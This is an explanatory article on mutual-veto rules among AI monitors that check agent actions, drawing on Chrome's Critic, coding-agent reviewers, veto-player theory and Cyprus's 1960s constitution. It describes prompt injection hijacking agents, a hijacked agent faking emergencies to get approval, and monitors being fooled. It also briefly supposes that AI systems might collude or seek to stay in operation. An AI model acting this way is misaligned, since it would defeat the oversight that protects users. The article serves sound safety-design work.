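# Mutual veto among AI monitors: when it makes AI systems safer and how it fails

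## What a mutual veto among AI monitors is

A mutual veto among AI monitors is a safety rule for AI systems that act on their own. Several monitors check each action before it runs, and any one of them can stop it. Since long before computers, governments that divide executive power among several office-holders have often let each of them block the others, and political scientists and economists have learned a good deal about the effects. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have recently started to automatically check some of their AI agents' actions before they run, and researchers have begun to study the effects of combining several such checks.

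An *agent* here means an AI system that proposes and carries out actions, such as clicking through a website, paying an invoice or editing code. A *monitor* is a system that judges a proposed action before it runs. It is usually a second AI model, but it can also be a fixed set of rules. A *veto* is the power to stop the action, but not to make the agent do something else instead.

### One monitor at work: Chrome's User Alignment Critic

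Google announced the User Alignment Critic in December 2025, as part of its plan to let Gemini, its AI model, operate the Chrome browser on a person's behalf. Someone might ask it to find a T-shirt and put it in the cart. To do so the model has to read web pages, and anyone can write a web page. The main new threat, according to Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, is indirect prompt injection: text on a malicious site, in an embedded frame or in a user review that the model takes for an instruction. The agent might then start a payment or send private data to a stranger. Google trains Gemini to resist known attacks, but Parker regards any model that reads such content as inherently vulnerable. Hence the second model, which works like this:

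1. The planner, the Gemini model that does the task, reads the request and the page and proposes the next action, say a click on "Add to cart".
2. The Critic, a separate model also built with Gemini, receives metadata about that action (in effect a description of it) and none of the unfiltered page content.
3. The Critic compares the action with the user's stated goal, and either approves or vetoes it.
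4. After an approval the browser performs the action. After a veto the action does not run, and the Critic sends feedback to the planner, which tries another plan.
5. If the planner fails repeatedly, it can return control to the user.

The design's central idea is to keep page content away from the Critic, so that a poisoned page has no direct way to reach it. Parker acknowledges that the Critic therefore has less context than the planner. If a shop's page mislabels an item, the description "add the blue T-shirt to the cart" may match the user's goal, and the Critic presumably has little else to judge by.

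When the Critic vetoes a click, the page stays as it was. The unchanged page is the *default*, meaning what holds if no proposal passes. Political scientists call this the status quo or the reversion point. A veto keeps the default in place, so how good the veto is depends on how good the default is. For a shopping task the default is mild, because at worst the user has to do the shopping. The default is worse when a veto stops an agent halfway through moving a company's database.

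A monitor can err in two ways. If a planted instruction makes the planner propose a payment and the Critic approves it, that is a *missed bad action*. If the user did want the shirt and the Critic stops the click, that is a *blocked good action*. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) defines corresponding terms for an approval rule as a whole. A rule is safe if it never runs a bad action, and live if it never blocks a good one. Either property is easy to get alone. For example, a monitor that vetoed everything would be perfectly safe but useless, because it would block every good action too.

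Neither of Google's two main accounts of the Critic, Parker and Berschadski (2026), gives rates for either error. Berschadski's *Future Mode Part 2* describes the Critic in August 2026 as part of Chrome's "auto browse" feature, still working from metadata alone.

Coding agents have a similar component. In OpenAI's Codex, the reviewer is itself a Codex agent with a narrower job, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* defines as deciding whether a specific boundary-crossing action should run. Anthropic's Claude Code sends each tool call through a classifier that looks for irreversible or destructive actions and for actions aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that after a block the agent usually finds a safer way or asks. Like the Critic, this classifier has a restricted view. It does not see the results of tool calls, so that a malicious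 file cannot manipulate it. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed* notes that the classifier can let risky actions through when the context is ambiguous and can also block harmless ones.

OpenAI reports that most Codex actions run inside a sandbox, a sealed-off working area, and need no review. Its reviewer approves around 99% of the rest, and sessions stop for a human about 200 times less often than when a person approves actions by hand. These figures show how rarely the reviewer objects, but not how many of the actions it approved were bad or how many of those it refused were good.

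Blocking good actions can reduce safety as well as convenience, because people may bypass a monitor that raises too many false alarms. When OpenAI trained a different tool, a model that reviews code for faults, it deliberately gave up some detections to get fewer false alarms, reasoning that people bypass checks that are slow or noisy.

### From one veto to several

Chrome already has more than one component that can stop the agent. A gating function decides which websites are relevant to the task, and the planner cannot add a new one without its approval. A classifier checks every page for prompt injection and can block actions based on a malicious page. Before making a purchase or sending a message, the agent tries to pause and get the user's permission. A purchase therefore has to get past the Critic, the gating function, the classifier and the user, each of which checks for something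 different. Parker calls this a layered defence, and it works almost like a mutual veto.

*Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) states the basic rule formally. Let M be the set of monitors, and let r_m(p) be the response of monitor m to proposal p. The system accepts p if r_m(p) = Accept for every m in M, and rejects it otherwise. The paper stresses that the rule has no stage for deliberation, so a single veto is final. It uses the rule as a baseline for comparison with rules that let more proposals pass. Each monitor under this rule is a *veto player*, political scientists' term for a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the default.

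A result in *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) implies how adding a veto affects the two errors. The paper studies an agent that orders stock for an organisation. Three checks test whether the agent has the authority to place each order, whether the organisation can afford it, and whether the evidence behind it is valid. If a hold by any check is final, the sequence of the checks makes no difference, and adding a check never makes the whole system more permissive. Because the checks are deterministic programs, the work is relevant to the logic of the rule but provides little evidence about how well an AI model judges.

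If the existing monitors keep giving the same verdicts, adding another monitor with a veto can block more actions but can't let through any that were already blocked. The system may therefore miss fewer harmful actions and block more harmless ones. How much each number changes depends on how often the monitors err and how often they err together.

The result holds only if no check alters the action, but Besanson's evidence check does. When it finds a corrupted unit price, it substitutes a trusted one. The agent then orders a different quantity and the total changes, so the order is no longer the one the authority check approved. Besanson's remedy is to rerun every check on the altered order. A pure veto avoids this problem. Chrome's Critic, for example, only sends feedback, and the planner's next proposal goes through the check as a new action. This also gives a hijacked planner another attempt.

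### How it differs from voting, averaging and reporting

Suppose three monitors judge a payment, and two approve while one objects. A mutual veto stops the payment, while *majority voting* lets it through. An attacker who wants a fraudulent payment to go through must fool all three monitors under a mutual veto, but only two under majority voting. An attacker who wants to hold up a legitimate payment needs to fool only one monitor under a mutual veto, but two under majority voting. Zanolini describes requiring every layer to approve as the safest of all approval rules and the least live.

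*Averaging* lets strong approval from some monitors make up for an objection from another. In Besanson's notation, each check i has a weight w_i and gives a score s_i between 0 and 1, where 0 means that it holds the action. The action runs if the weighted sum Σ w_i s_i reaches a threshold τ. When one check scores 0, the highest possible sum is the total weight of the other checks. If L* is the largest such total across all the checks, an action can run despite a veto exactly when τ ≤ L*.

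With three checks of weight 1 and a threshold of 2.5, two perfect scores add up to only 2, so any single check can stop an action. Lowering the threshold to 2 removes each check's veto, perhaps without anyone noticing. The 2.5 threshold also stops an action that scores 0.8 on all three checks, a total of 2.4, even though no check held it. Besanson examined 264 combinations of weights and thresholds. The most permissive let through 48 of the 98 response patterns in which at least one check held the action, while the veto rule let through none. Besanson considers weighted scores suitable for choosing among actions that have already passed every hard requirement.

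Monitors that only report an action don't stop it. In AI control, the field that studies how weaker monitors can oversee a possibly misaligned model, a monitor usually returns a suspicion score that determines what a human audits, as Zanolini points out. Chrome's work log simply lists each step the agent takes. A user who is watching can pause the task, so the veto belongs to the user. Reporting may be enough for a step that can be undone, but a report on a completed bank transfer comes too late to prevent it.

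### Proposals to divide power among AI systems

The checks described so far guard one agent working for one user or organisation. Other writers want to apply the same principle to a whole government or economy, and they describe this in the language of constitutions. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a training method, the constitution is a set of written principles that a single model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda for AI agents in buildings, contrasts this with rules that operate while agents run and determine what they may do, whatever they are inclined to do. The proposals below use run-time rules of this kind.

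The broadest vision comes from three researchers affiliated with a Google team. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect governments to need AI systems that check those of companies and other branches of government, and vice versa, on the principle that "power must check power". For example, a labour department's AI might audit a firm's hiring algorithm, and a court's AI might evaluate the executive's risk assessments. Auditing and evaluating are forms of reporting, however, and the essay is not a design that settles which system could stop another.

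Discussions of catastrophic risk include a more drastic idea, which is also only a sketch. Separate organisations would each train a very capable AI system, the systems would monitor one another, and significant actions would need agreement among several of them. The hope is that no single system would have to be trustworthy, as long as they did not all fail in the same way. But systems with separate origins may still develop the same aims, such as staying in operation, or coordinate without exchanging messages. People would also have to settle disputes between systems that argue better than they do, and giving systems the power to shut down rivals could encourage false alarms and pre-emptive strikes.

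*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a far more detailed design, intended for an economy of agents with many different owners. The agents legislate by writing rules as smart contracts, which are programs that run as written on a public blockchain. Software executes the rules, humans adjudicate, and penalties fall on the owner of an offending agent. Ruan and Zhang, who work at the NetX Foundation, hope that if every agent answers to its owner, the whole system will behave as people intend.

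The scheme gives vetoes to an automatic review, which can reject a rule the agents have passed, for instance because it breaks a budget limit, and to a safety module, which can freeze suspicious work until a human panel looks at it. No single agent can block a rule, because the agents choose rules by ranked ballot with a 60% quorum. Ruan and Zhang concede that nothing protects the system if the human branch is compromised and most agents are hostile. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran small pilots with five agents and mock contracts, but the main experiments were still in progress when they wrote, and they list all their claims as hypotheses.

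In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, Goujon (2026) proposes a system for large companies in which one layer of AI agents proposes an action, a rule-based policy engine approves or refuses it, and another layer issues the permit the action needs to run. For example, if the agents propose changing network routing during a software deployment and a policy forbids it, the engine refuses and the agents must find another solution. The issuing layer can also refuse. This is a mutual veto with two members because an action needs approval from both the policy engine and the issuing layer.

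Goujon, who works at IBM France, took the principle of checks and balances from Chang's *A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment* (2025), in which a language model acts as the executive and two other components act as the legislature and judiciary. Goujon's book is conceptual and contains no measurements. Goujon acknowledges that false information fed to the policy engine produces a false verdict, and that an attacker who takes over the engine's governing agent can widen what the system permits. Goujon also describes the argument that the layers will not collude as heuristic.

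Two other works are better supported, though neither tests a mutual veto. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) analyzes mathematically how to divide decisions among agents. In its example, a company first lets one AI agent decide which lake each of six factories dumps its pollutant into, then gives three agents two factories each. The right division can protect against one rogue agent, or against a given number of colluding agents if oversight overlaps more, but some decision structures don't allow such a division. *Institutional AI* (2026) separates the component that detects a violation from the one that imposes a consequence. Its authors have tested the approach in simulated markets, where they measured collusion between AI sellers under monitoring and sanctions. Unlike a veto, which is meant to prevent a violation, sanctions follow one and deter the next.

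Most of these schemes rest on the expectation that another body with the power to object makes harm less likely. Besanson's result supports this for missed bad actions, provided the other monitors' verdicts stay the same. It does not show how many good actions the vetoes block, how much harm the default does, or whether monitors judge as carefully when others share the work. Designers and auditors therefore need to know when adding vetoes reduces harm and what drawbacks it has. Governments have used vetoes for much longer than AI developers have, but the comparison is limited because office-holders bargain and pursue their own interests, while two AI monitors may be copies of the same model.

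## Checking what happens when a monitor says no

Before giving a monitor a veto, a designer should work out what the system will do by default each time the monitor uses it. If several monitors can object, that default may stay in place for a long time. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) sets out the main theory of when vetoes make a default hard to change. It deals with presidents, parliaments and parties, but much of the reasoning applies to anything that can refuse a proposal.

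### Winset, core and absorption

Tsebelis compared countries with very different institutions by a single measure, their capacity to change policy. A constitution creates some veto players, such as the US president, House and Senate, while others are parties in a coalition government. The capacity for change falls as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move apart, and as the members of each one become more alike.

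To get exact predictions, the theory assumes that each veto player has a favourite policy, its *ideal point*, and accepts a proposal if it is closer to that point than the default is, and rejects it if it is further away. The *winset* of a default is the set of proposals that every player accepts. If the winset is empty, nothing can replace the default. The *unanimity core* is the set of all defaults with an empty winset. On a single scale, it runs from the lowest ideal point to the highest.

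Suppose an agent pays a company's bills, and a setting from 0 to 10 controls its caution. At 0 it pays everything without asking, and at 10 it asks a person before every payment. The default is 2. Three monitors, with ideal points at 4, 5 and 6, can each veto a new setting. If the default d lies below a monitor's ideal point x, the monitor accepts anything between d and 2x − d, which is the point equally far away on the other side:

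- The monitor at 4 accepts settings between 2 and 6.
- The monitor at 5 accepts settings between 2 and 8.
- The monitor at 6 accepts settings between 2 and 10.

The winset is the overlap, from 2 to 6. A proposal of 5 passes, but a proposal of 7 fails because it is three steps from the monitor at 4, while the default is two steps from it. Anything between 2 and 6 would pass, so whoever writes the proposal has a good deal of power over the result.

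If the default were 5 instead, the monitor at 5 would veto any change. If it were 4.5, the monitor at 4 would veto a higher setting and the monitor at 6 would veto a lower one. The same is true of every default from 4 to 6, so this range is the core.

With a default of 2, a fourth monitor at 5.5 accepts anything up to 9, so the winset remains 2 to 6. The core does not change either. This illustrates the *absorption rule*, which is that a new veto player whose position lies inside the existing core does not change what can pass. A fifth monitor, at 8, lies outside the core and extends it to 4–8. The table shows the winset for several defaults.

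| Default | Monitors at 4, 5 and 6 | With a fourth at 5.5 | With a fifth at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 |
| 5 | empty | empty | empty |
| 7 | 5 to 7 | 5 to 7 | empty |
| 10 | 2 to 10 | 2 to 10 | 6 to 10 |

The very cautious monitor at 8 makes no difference when the default is 2. It can stop the company from relaxing a strict setting, but it can't tighten a loose one, because a veto only prevents change. By contrast, a careless monitor at 2 would make the default's winset empty, so the agent would keep paying most bills without asking, however many cautious monitors the designer added.

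Absorption also works when proposals differ in more than one respect. Tsebelis (2000) proves this by contradiction in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*. Suppose the existing players all prefer some proposal to the default, but a new player prefers the default. Then the line halfway between the proposal and the default (a plane in higher dimensions) has all the existing players on the proposal's side and the new player on the default's side. The new player therefore can't be inside the core, which is the area enclosed by the existing players' positions.

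The French presidency illustrates the rule. A president from the same camp as the parliamentary majority is absorbed, so the power to refuse a signature hardly matters. When President Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign ordinances from its government. The majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

Unlike the veto players in the theory, AI monitors make mistakes. The theory assumes that players know what they are voting on, and under that assumption a monitor at 5.5 is redundant. But if the other monitors sometimes misread proposals, the monitor at 5.5 may catch a harmful proposal that they missed. Monitors may also check entirely different things, as those in Chrome do, and then their positions don't fit on one scale.

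A monitor might also judge only whether a proposal is cautious enough, without comparing it with the default. *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof, 2003) discusses similar behaviour among opposition parties, which may reject a small improvement because helping the government could lose them votes. Ganghof measures this behaviour with a "sacrifice ratio", which is the greatest distance from its ideal point that a player will tolerate, divided by the default's distance from that point. In Tsebelis's theory the ratio is 1. If the monitor at 6 had a ratio of 0.5, it would tolerate a distance of only 2 and reject every setting below 4. The winset would shrink from 2–6 to 4–6. A proposal to move from 2 to 3.5 would then fail, although all three monitors consider 3.5 safer than 2.

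### How well the theory predicts real governments

In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) tested the theory on laws and decrees about working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries from 1981 to 1991. The data came from an International Labour Organization database and an encyclopedia of labour law. Tsebelis mainly predicted that governments whose parties stood further apart would produce fewer significant laws. He also expected more significant laws from governments that lasted longer, and from those that differed more from their predecessors.

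The data, which covered 75 significant laws, fitted the predictions, but the effect was modest. By Ganghof's account, the most divided government produced on average about one labour law fewer than a single-party government. The finding also depended heavily on four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Without them, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Three of the four had lasted very long, which gave them more time to pass laws.

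*Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) reports that countries with many veto players pass more laws overall than countries with few, but fewer significant ones. Veto players seem to let small changes through more readily than large ones.

A much larger test had mixed results. Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017), in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, collected about 5,600 social, labour, economic and tax reforms in 13 countries over roughly 20 years, mostly by coding more than 1,000 country reports from the Economist Intelligence Unit. Across all governments, the distance between the outermost governing parties had no detectable effect on the number of reforms. But greater distance did reduce reforms in minimal winning cabinets, which are coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left. The model predicted about 21 reforms a year in these cabinets when the parties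 were closest together and about 14 when they were furthest apart.

This pattern makes sense if some parties that the theory counts as veto players do not have a veto. In a coalition with votes to spare, the others can outvote one member. A minority government needs support from opposition parties, which the usual count leaves out. Similarly, an AI monitor is not a veto player if the agent can do the same thing through a tool the monitor does not check, as the French majority did with its laws.

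Becher's *Constraining Ministerial Power* is more favourable to the theory. In 20 industrial democracies between 1973 and 2000, veto players limited ministers' ability to change unemployment insurance and job protection in line with their party's aims.

Ganghof also argues that if researchers decide only after seeing the outcome who counts as a veto player and what each one wants, they can make almost any outcome fit the theory. Preferences are especially hard to measure. Tsebelis relied mainly on experts' ratings of parties on a left–right scale, which are a poor guide to what a party thinks of a particular labour law. If the test had failed, defenders could have blamed the ratings, so Ganghof doubts that it could have refuted the theory. Preferences may also change. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand made large cuts too,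 probably because they had changed their minds about what high rates would achieve.

These criticisms do not change the arithmetic of winsets, which follows from the assumptions, but they do make it unwise to use the number of vetoes alone to predict how often a real system will get stuck. An AI designer can test a monitor on as many proposals as they like, so its position is much easier to estimate than a political party's. The estimate may no longer hold after an update to the model or its instructions.

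### A veto protects a bad default as well as a good one

Tsebelis takes no position on whether stability is desirable in general. Whether people should want the status quo to be hard or easy to change depends on whether they like it, which Tsebelis calls a tautology that people ignore surprisingly often. Examples Tsebelis gives of a status quo worth keeping include established civil rights. Examples of one worth changing quickly include rule by a small minority, as in South Africa under apartheid, and a good situation that an outside shock has upset.

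A mutual veto among AI monitors makes harm less likely if what happens after a veto is safe. If the default is already causing harm, each added monitor with a veto can block the change that would stop it.

The default is also easy to misidentify. It is usually the status quo, but legal rules can specify something else, so Tsebelis notes that "default outcome" would be a more exact term. For example, if parliament votes against renewing a law with an expiry date, the law lapses. Poland's liberum veto, which let one deputy stop the parliament's work, is a more famous case of obstruction, but Cyprus illustrates the problem of the default better.

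### Cyprus, 1960–63

Cyprus became independent from Britain in August 1960, after a conflict in which most Greek Cypriots wanted union with Greece and many Turkish Cypriots wanted partition. The new constitution was meant to prevent either community from dominating the other. Greek Cypriots elected the president, Archbishop Makarios, and Turkish Cypriots elected the vice-president, Fazıl Küçük. According to the Government of Cyprus's *Cyprus at a Glance*, each had a final veto over cabinet decisions and laws on foreign affairs, defence and security.

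Cyprus's parliament had 35 Greek Cypriot and 15 Turkish Cypriot members. Laws on taxes and municipalities needed a separate majority in each group. Makarios later complained, in a memorandum reposted as *point 5 of november 30 1963 proposal* (2011), that a bill could fail with 42 votes in favour because 8 Turkish Cypriot members opposed it. If only three Turkish Cypriot members voted, two could defeat a bill.

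#### Taxes

The constitution allowed the old colonial tax laws to continue only until the end of 1960. After that the state needed new ones, which required both majorities. According to Papastylianos's *The Causes of the 1963 Constitutional Breakdown*, Turkish Cypriot members refused to vote for several tax laws because the government had not given their community the 30% of civil service posts that the constitution promised. Makarios, who was a party to the dispute, claimed that the state had no tax legislation for several months and that a later income tax bill also failed. The two communities eventually passed separate tax laws for their own members.

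Küçük's community had no particular objection to taxation, but its representatives blocked the tax laws because the default, a state without revenue, put pressure on the government over another issue. A monitor that only judges actions has no such motive, but a false alarm at the wrong moment could also trigger a harmful default.

#### The army

The constitution provided for an army of 2,000, 60% Greek Cypriot and 40% Turkish Cypriot, but did not specify whether the two groups would serve together. Makarios wanted full integration. Küçük accepted mixed battalions but insisted on separate companies within them. In August 1961 the cabinet chose a single integrated army by seven Greek Cypriot votes to three Turkish Cypriot votes, and Küçük vetoed the plan. Country Studies' *1963 Constitutional Breakdown*, a US Library of Congress account, dates the veto to 20 October and adds that he never used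 the power again.

The immediate result was that Cyprus had no army. Makarios said the country could not afford one anyway, and planning stopped. But each community developed paramilitary forces, and by the time fighting broke out, Cyprus had two armed camps instead of a joint army.

#### Municipalities

The constitution required separate Turkish Cypriot municipalities in the five largest towns. Greek Cypriots feared that these would prepare the way for partition. Temporary laws kept the old municipalities going until 31 December 1962, and the Turkish Cypriot members proposed extending them for another year. This time the Greek Cypriot majority voted no, so from 1 January 1963 Cyprus had no legal municipalities.

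Both sides then bypassed the deadlock. The Greek Cypriot majority in the cabinet appointed boards to run the towns, and the Turkish Cypriots' communal chamber passed its own law to keep their municipalities. In April the constitutional court annulled both measures. Its neutral president, the German jurist Ernst Forsthoff, resigned in May.

#### The collapse

On 30 November 1963 Makarios proposed thirteen amendments. According to UNFICYP, the United Nations peacekeeping force in Cyprus, they would have abolished, among other things, the president's and vice-president's vetoes and the separate majorities in parliament. Turkey rejected them. Fighting began in December, and Papastylianos cites figures of 136 Turkish Cypriots and 30 Greek Cypriots killed between 21 December and 1 January. About 25,000 Turkish Cypriots fled their villages. Turkish Cypriot officials left the government, and UN peacekeepers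 arrived in 1964.

That year the parliament, by then in effect a Greek Cypriot body, passed laws that created a National Guard and restored the income tax (Country Studies, *1964-74 Situation*). As the theory predicts, the default could change again once one group of veto players had gone, though losing a group this way is a bad way to make change possible.

The vetoes explain the harm done by particular disputes better than they explain the war. Without agreement, the state lost its taxes, its towns lost their legal councils, and the army never came into being. The sources also describe wider problems. The Government of Cyprus' *The Cyprus Question* blames a divisive and rigid constitution. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Constitution* presents the tax refusals as a protest against the government's failure to carry that constitution out. Papastylianos emphasises that Greek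 Cypriots felt foreign powers had imposed the settlement, while Turkish Cypriots regarded it as their protection. Papastylianos' later essay, *The role of “smallness” in the Cyprus constitutional breakdown of 1963*, adds the scarcity of organised parties and the country's weak position towards outside powers.

### The case that vetoes keep the peace

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth draws nearly the opposite lesson from divided societies. In *The Worst Form Of Government (Except For Everything Else We’ve Tried)*, he argues that successful democracies give each major faction a de facto veto and hold ordinary votes within the factions. If 51% of a country can do whatever it likes to the other 49%, the minority may decide it has more to gain from rebellion than from elections.

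Wentworth's main example is the United States before the Civil War. The South could block legislation because of how the two houses of Congress counted votes. By late 1860, Kansas was about to join as a state aligned with the North, which would have ended this power. South Carolina seceded in December, and ten more states followed within months. Wentworth also points to Iraq, where Shiites won 48% of the seats in the 2005 elections and a sectarian government later tried to limit the power of Sunnis and Kurds. Wentworth's best guess is that a veto for each group would have basically prevented the rise of ISIL and the Iraqi civil war.

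Readers of the essay objected that Britain has been stable even though a party with a large majority can usually govern without the minority's consent. Lebanon has tried to balance its factions, but one reader doubted that its system would survive a new census. Another thought that giving everyone a veto would make government too indecisive. This reader thought a large minority should be able to block bills it hates, but not those it mildly dislikes.

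Another problem with the American example is that the default the South's veto protected was slavery, and the enslaved people had no veto. Wentworth expects this objection and replies that civil war is still bad, other things being equal. That is true, but peace among the veto players can be very harmful to everyone else.

Still, Cyprus gives the argument some support. Turkish Cypriots considered the vetoes essential to their security, and the fighting began about three weeks after Makarios proposed to abolish them. A veto can reassure a group that would otherwise fight or leave, even if it makes government slower and worse.

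How far this argument applies to AI depends on whom the monitors represent. If one company builds three monitors to check its own agent, they don't represent separate communities that might rebel after losing a vote, so keeping the peace is no reason to give each monitor a veto. The argument is more relevant to systems that serve several owners, who may refuse to take part unless they can block decisions that would harm them.

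### Finding the default for three kinds of action

A designer can identify the default by imagining that a monitor has just vetoed an action and describing the situation an hour, a day and a month later. The events in Cyprus suggest what to look for:

- Does anything expire in the meantime, as the tax laws did?
- Does the situation get worse while nothing happens, as it did when paramilitary forces took the place of an army?
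- Will someone go around the veto, as both sides did over the municipalities?
- Can the same action run later, at about the same cost?

#### An irreversible payment

Suppose an agent proposes to transfer €40,000 to a new supplier and a monitor objects, so the money stays in the account. A month later, the supplier may be annoyed and may charge a late fee, but the company can still pay. If the transfer had gone to a fraudster, the company might never have recovered the money. The default of not paying is much safer than a mistaken payment, so this is a good use of a mutual veto.

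The answer changes if the payment renews an insurance policy that expires at midnight, because a veto at 11 p.m. leaves the company uninsured. The designer can avoid this by making the agent submit such payments several days early, so a person has time to look into the objection.

#### A security patch

Suppose an agent proposes to install a patch for a flaw that attackers already know about. A veto leaves the flaw open, and the danger grows as more attackers learn to exploit it, even though keeping the same software looks cautious. Every monitor with a veto increases the chance of delaying the patch.

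The monitors are still needed, since a faulty patch can take a service down and a hijacked agent might present malicious code as a patch. But the designer can change what happens by default after a veto. For example, a veto could disconnect the server from the public internet until a person decides whether to apply the patch. This would suit a company's test server, but perhaps not a server holding a hospital's patient records, where losing access might be more dangerous than the unpatched flaw.

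Telling the monitors what will happen if they refuse also helps. When the default in the numerical example falls from 2 to 0, the winset widens from 2–6 to 0–8, because more proposals improve on a worse default. Monitors can respond this way only if they know the default has worsened. The information should not come from the agent alone, because a hijacked agent could invent an emergency to get its proposal approved.

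#### Stopping a process that is already running

Suppose an agent is already copying customer files to an outside server. If the command to stop it needs every monitor's approval, a single objection lets the copying continue. The veto rule is meant to prevent harm, but here it allows harm because the process continues by default.

The remedy is to reverse the question, so that the system asks the monitors, say every minute, whether the copying may continue and stops it unless they all agree. The monitors and their vetoes are the same as before, but an objection now ends the copying. So does a monitor's crash or failure to answer, which is usually what the designer wants when customer data is leaving the company.

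Some processes are dangerous to interrupt. If an agent moving a database to a new system stops halfway, some records may be in the old system, some in the new one and some in neither. Before such a task begins, the designer needs to prepare a better default than stopping immediately, such as finishing the current batch and then pausing, or restoring a backup. A monitor that objects halfway through can only choose between the outcomes the designer has made possible.

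## Choosing how many monitors get a veto

Once the default is tolerable, a designer has to decide how many monitors can impose it. The right number depends on how often monitors err, how rare bad actions are, and how much harm each kind of error does.

### What each extra veto prevents and what it blocks

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are bad. Each monitor misses 10% of the bad actions and blocks 5% of the good ones. A single monitor lets through 1 bad action on average and blocks about 500 good ones. Assume for now that the monitors err independently, so a mistake by one doesn't make another more likely to make the same mistake.

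A bad action gets past n vetoes only if all n monitors miss it, and a good action runs only if all n approve it. If each monitor misses a share m of bad actions and blocks a share f of good ones, the averages are:

- missed bad actions = 10 × mⁿ
- blocked good actions = 9,990 × (1 − (1 − f)ⁿ)

Three vetoes therefore let through 10 × 0.1³ = 0.01 bad actions, or one for every million actions the agent proposes. They also block about 1,425 good actions, or one in seven.

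Other rules require only k approvals from n monitors. If each monitor approves an action with probability p, the action runs with probability

h(k, n, p) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j monitors out of n. For a bad action p equals m, and for a good one it equals 1 − f.

| Rule | Missed bad actions | Blocked good actions |
|---|---|---|
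| One monitor | 1 | 500 |
| Two vetoes | 0.1 | 974 |
| Three vetoes | 0.01 | 1,425 |
| Five vetoes | 0.0001 | 2,260 |
| One approval out of three | 2.7 | 1 |
| Two approvals out of three | 0.28 | 72 |
| Three approvals out of five | 0.086 | 12 |
| Four approvals out of five | 0.0046 | 226 |

Requiring approval from two of three monitors misses fewer bad actions and blocks fewer good ones than using a single monitor. Requiring all three to approve stops another 0.27 bad actions but blocks another 1,352 good ones, or about 5,009 good actions for each bad one. With three monitors, a mutual veto is therefore the best rule only if missing a bad action is more than 5,009 times as harmful as blocking a good one. If it is between 29 and 5,009 times as harmful, approval by two of three is best. Below 29, one approval should be enough.

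If a wrong block wastes €0.10 of computing time, the mutual veto saves money when a missed bad action costs more than about €500. If a wrong block wastes €5 of staff time, that threshold rises to about €25,000.

If the designer considers only unanimous rules, the second veto blocks 527 good actions for each additional bad one it stops, the third blocks 5,009 and the fourth about 47,600. This ratio rises 9.5-fold with each added veto because the earlier monitors have already blocked most of the bad actions but few of the good ones.

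Wrong blocks sometimes cause little disruption. In Claude Code, a wrong block leads to a single retry, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system escalates to a human.

Retries also change the error rates. If the agent could try three times and each attempt got an independent verdict, three monitors with vetoes would let through 0.03 bad actions and permanently block only 29 good ones. Both numbers would be lower than with approval by two of three monitors. But monitors that see the same action again will probably reach the same verdict, so the benefit depends on the agent finding a different way to do the task.

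### What a disagreement between monitors reveals

Economists have studied the same trade-off in firms and governments. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways to arrange fallible evaluators who accept or reject projects. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if a lower office and then a higher office approve it. In a *polyarchy*, such as a market with two firms, a project that one firm rejects can go to the other, so one approval is enough. If each evaluator approves a project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

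A mutual veto uses the same decision rule as Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, even when no monitor ranks above another. Sah and Stiglitz point out that requiring every evaluator's approval is equivalent to letting any evaluator veto. For AI monitors, the two are equivalent only while every monitor responds. If one crashes, a system that requires its approval blocks the action, but a system that only checks for objections lets the action run.

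Sah and Stiglitz compare the two arrangements by looking at projects on which the evaluators disagree, since both arrangements accept what both evaluators like and reject what both dislike. If the disputed projects lose money on average, the hierarchy is better. In the example, two monitors would disagree about roughly 949 good actions and 1.8 bad ones, and dividing the first number by the second gives the figure of 527 for the second veto.

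With three monitors, a lone objection is even weaker evidence. An objection multiplies the odds that an action is bad by 0.9/0.05 = 18, while each approval divides them by 0.95/0.1 = 9.5. The odds start at 1 to 999, and after two approvals and one objection they are about 1 to 5,009. The mutual veto stops this action even though it is less likely to be bad than an action nobody has checked. Stopping it may still be right if the possible harm is enormous.

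These comparisons treat error rates as fixed, but Sah and Stiglitz also found that evaluators in a hierarchy have reason to be more lenient because someone else is checking.

### Adding monitors without adding vetoes

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees of any size. Let q = (1 − f)/m and r = f/(1 − m), and let β be the total damage from running every bad proposal divided by the total benefit from running every good one. Unanimity is the best rule when

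β ≥ r × qⁿ⁻¹.

In the example, q is 9.5 and r is 1/18. With three monitors, the break-even is again 5,009. With five, unanimity becomes the best rule only when a missed bad action is at least about 452,000 times as harmful as a blocked good one.

They also show that the best number of required approvals rises as a committee grows, but by less than the number of new members. A designer who adds monitors should therefore usually require more approvals, but not approval from every monitor. Requiring approval from four of five monitors lets through less than half as many bad actions as giving each of three monitors a veto, and it blocks less than a sixth as many good ones. It needs two more monitors, but no single monitor can stop an action.

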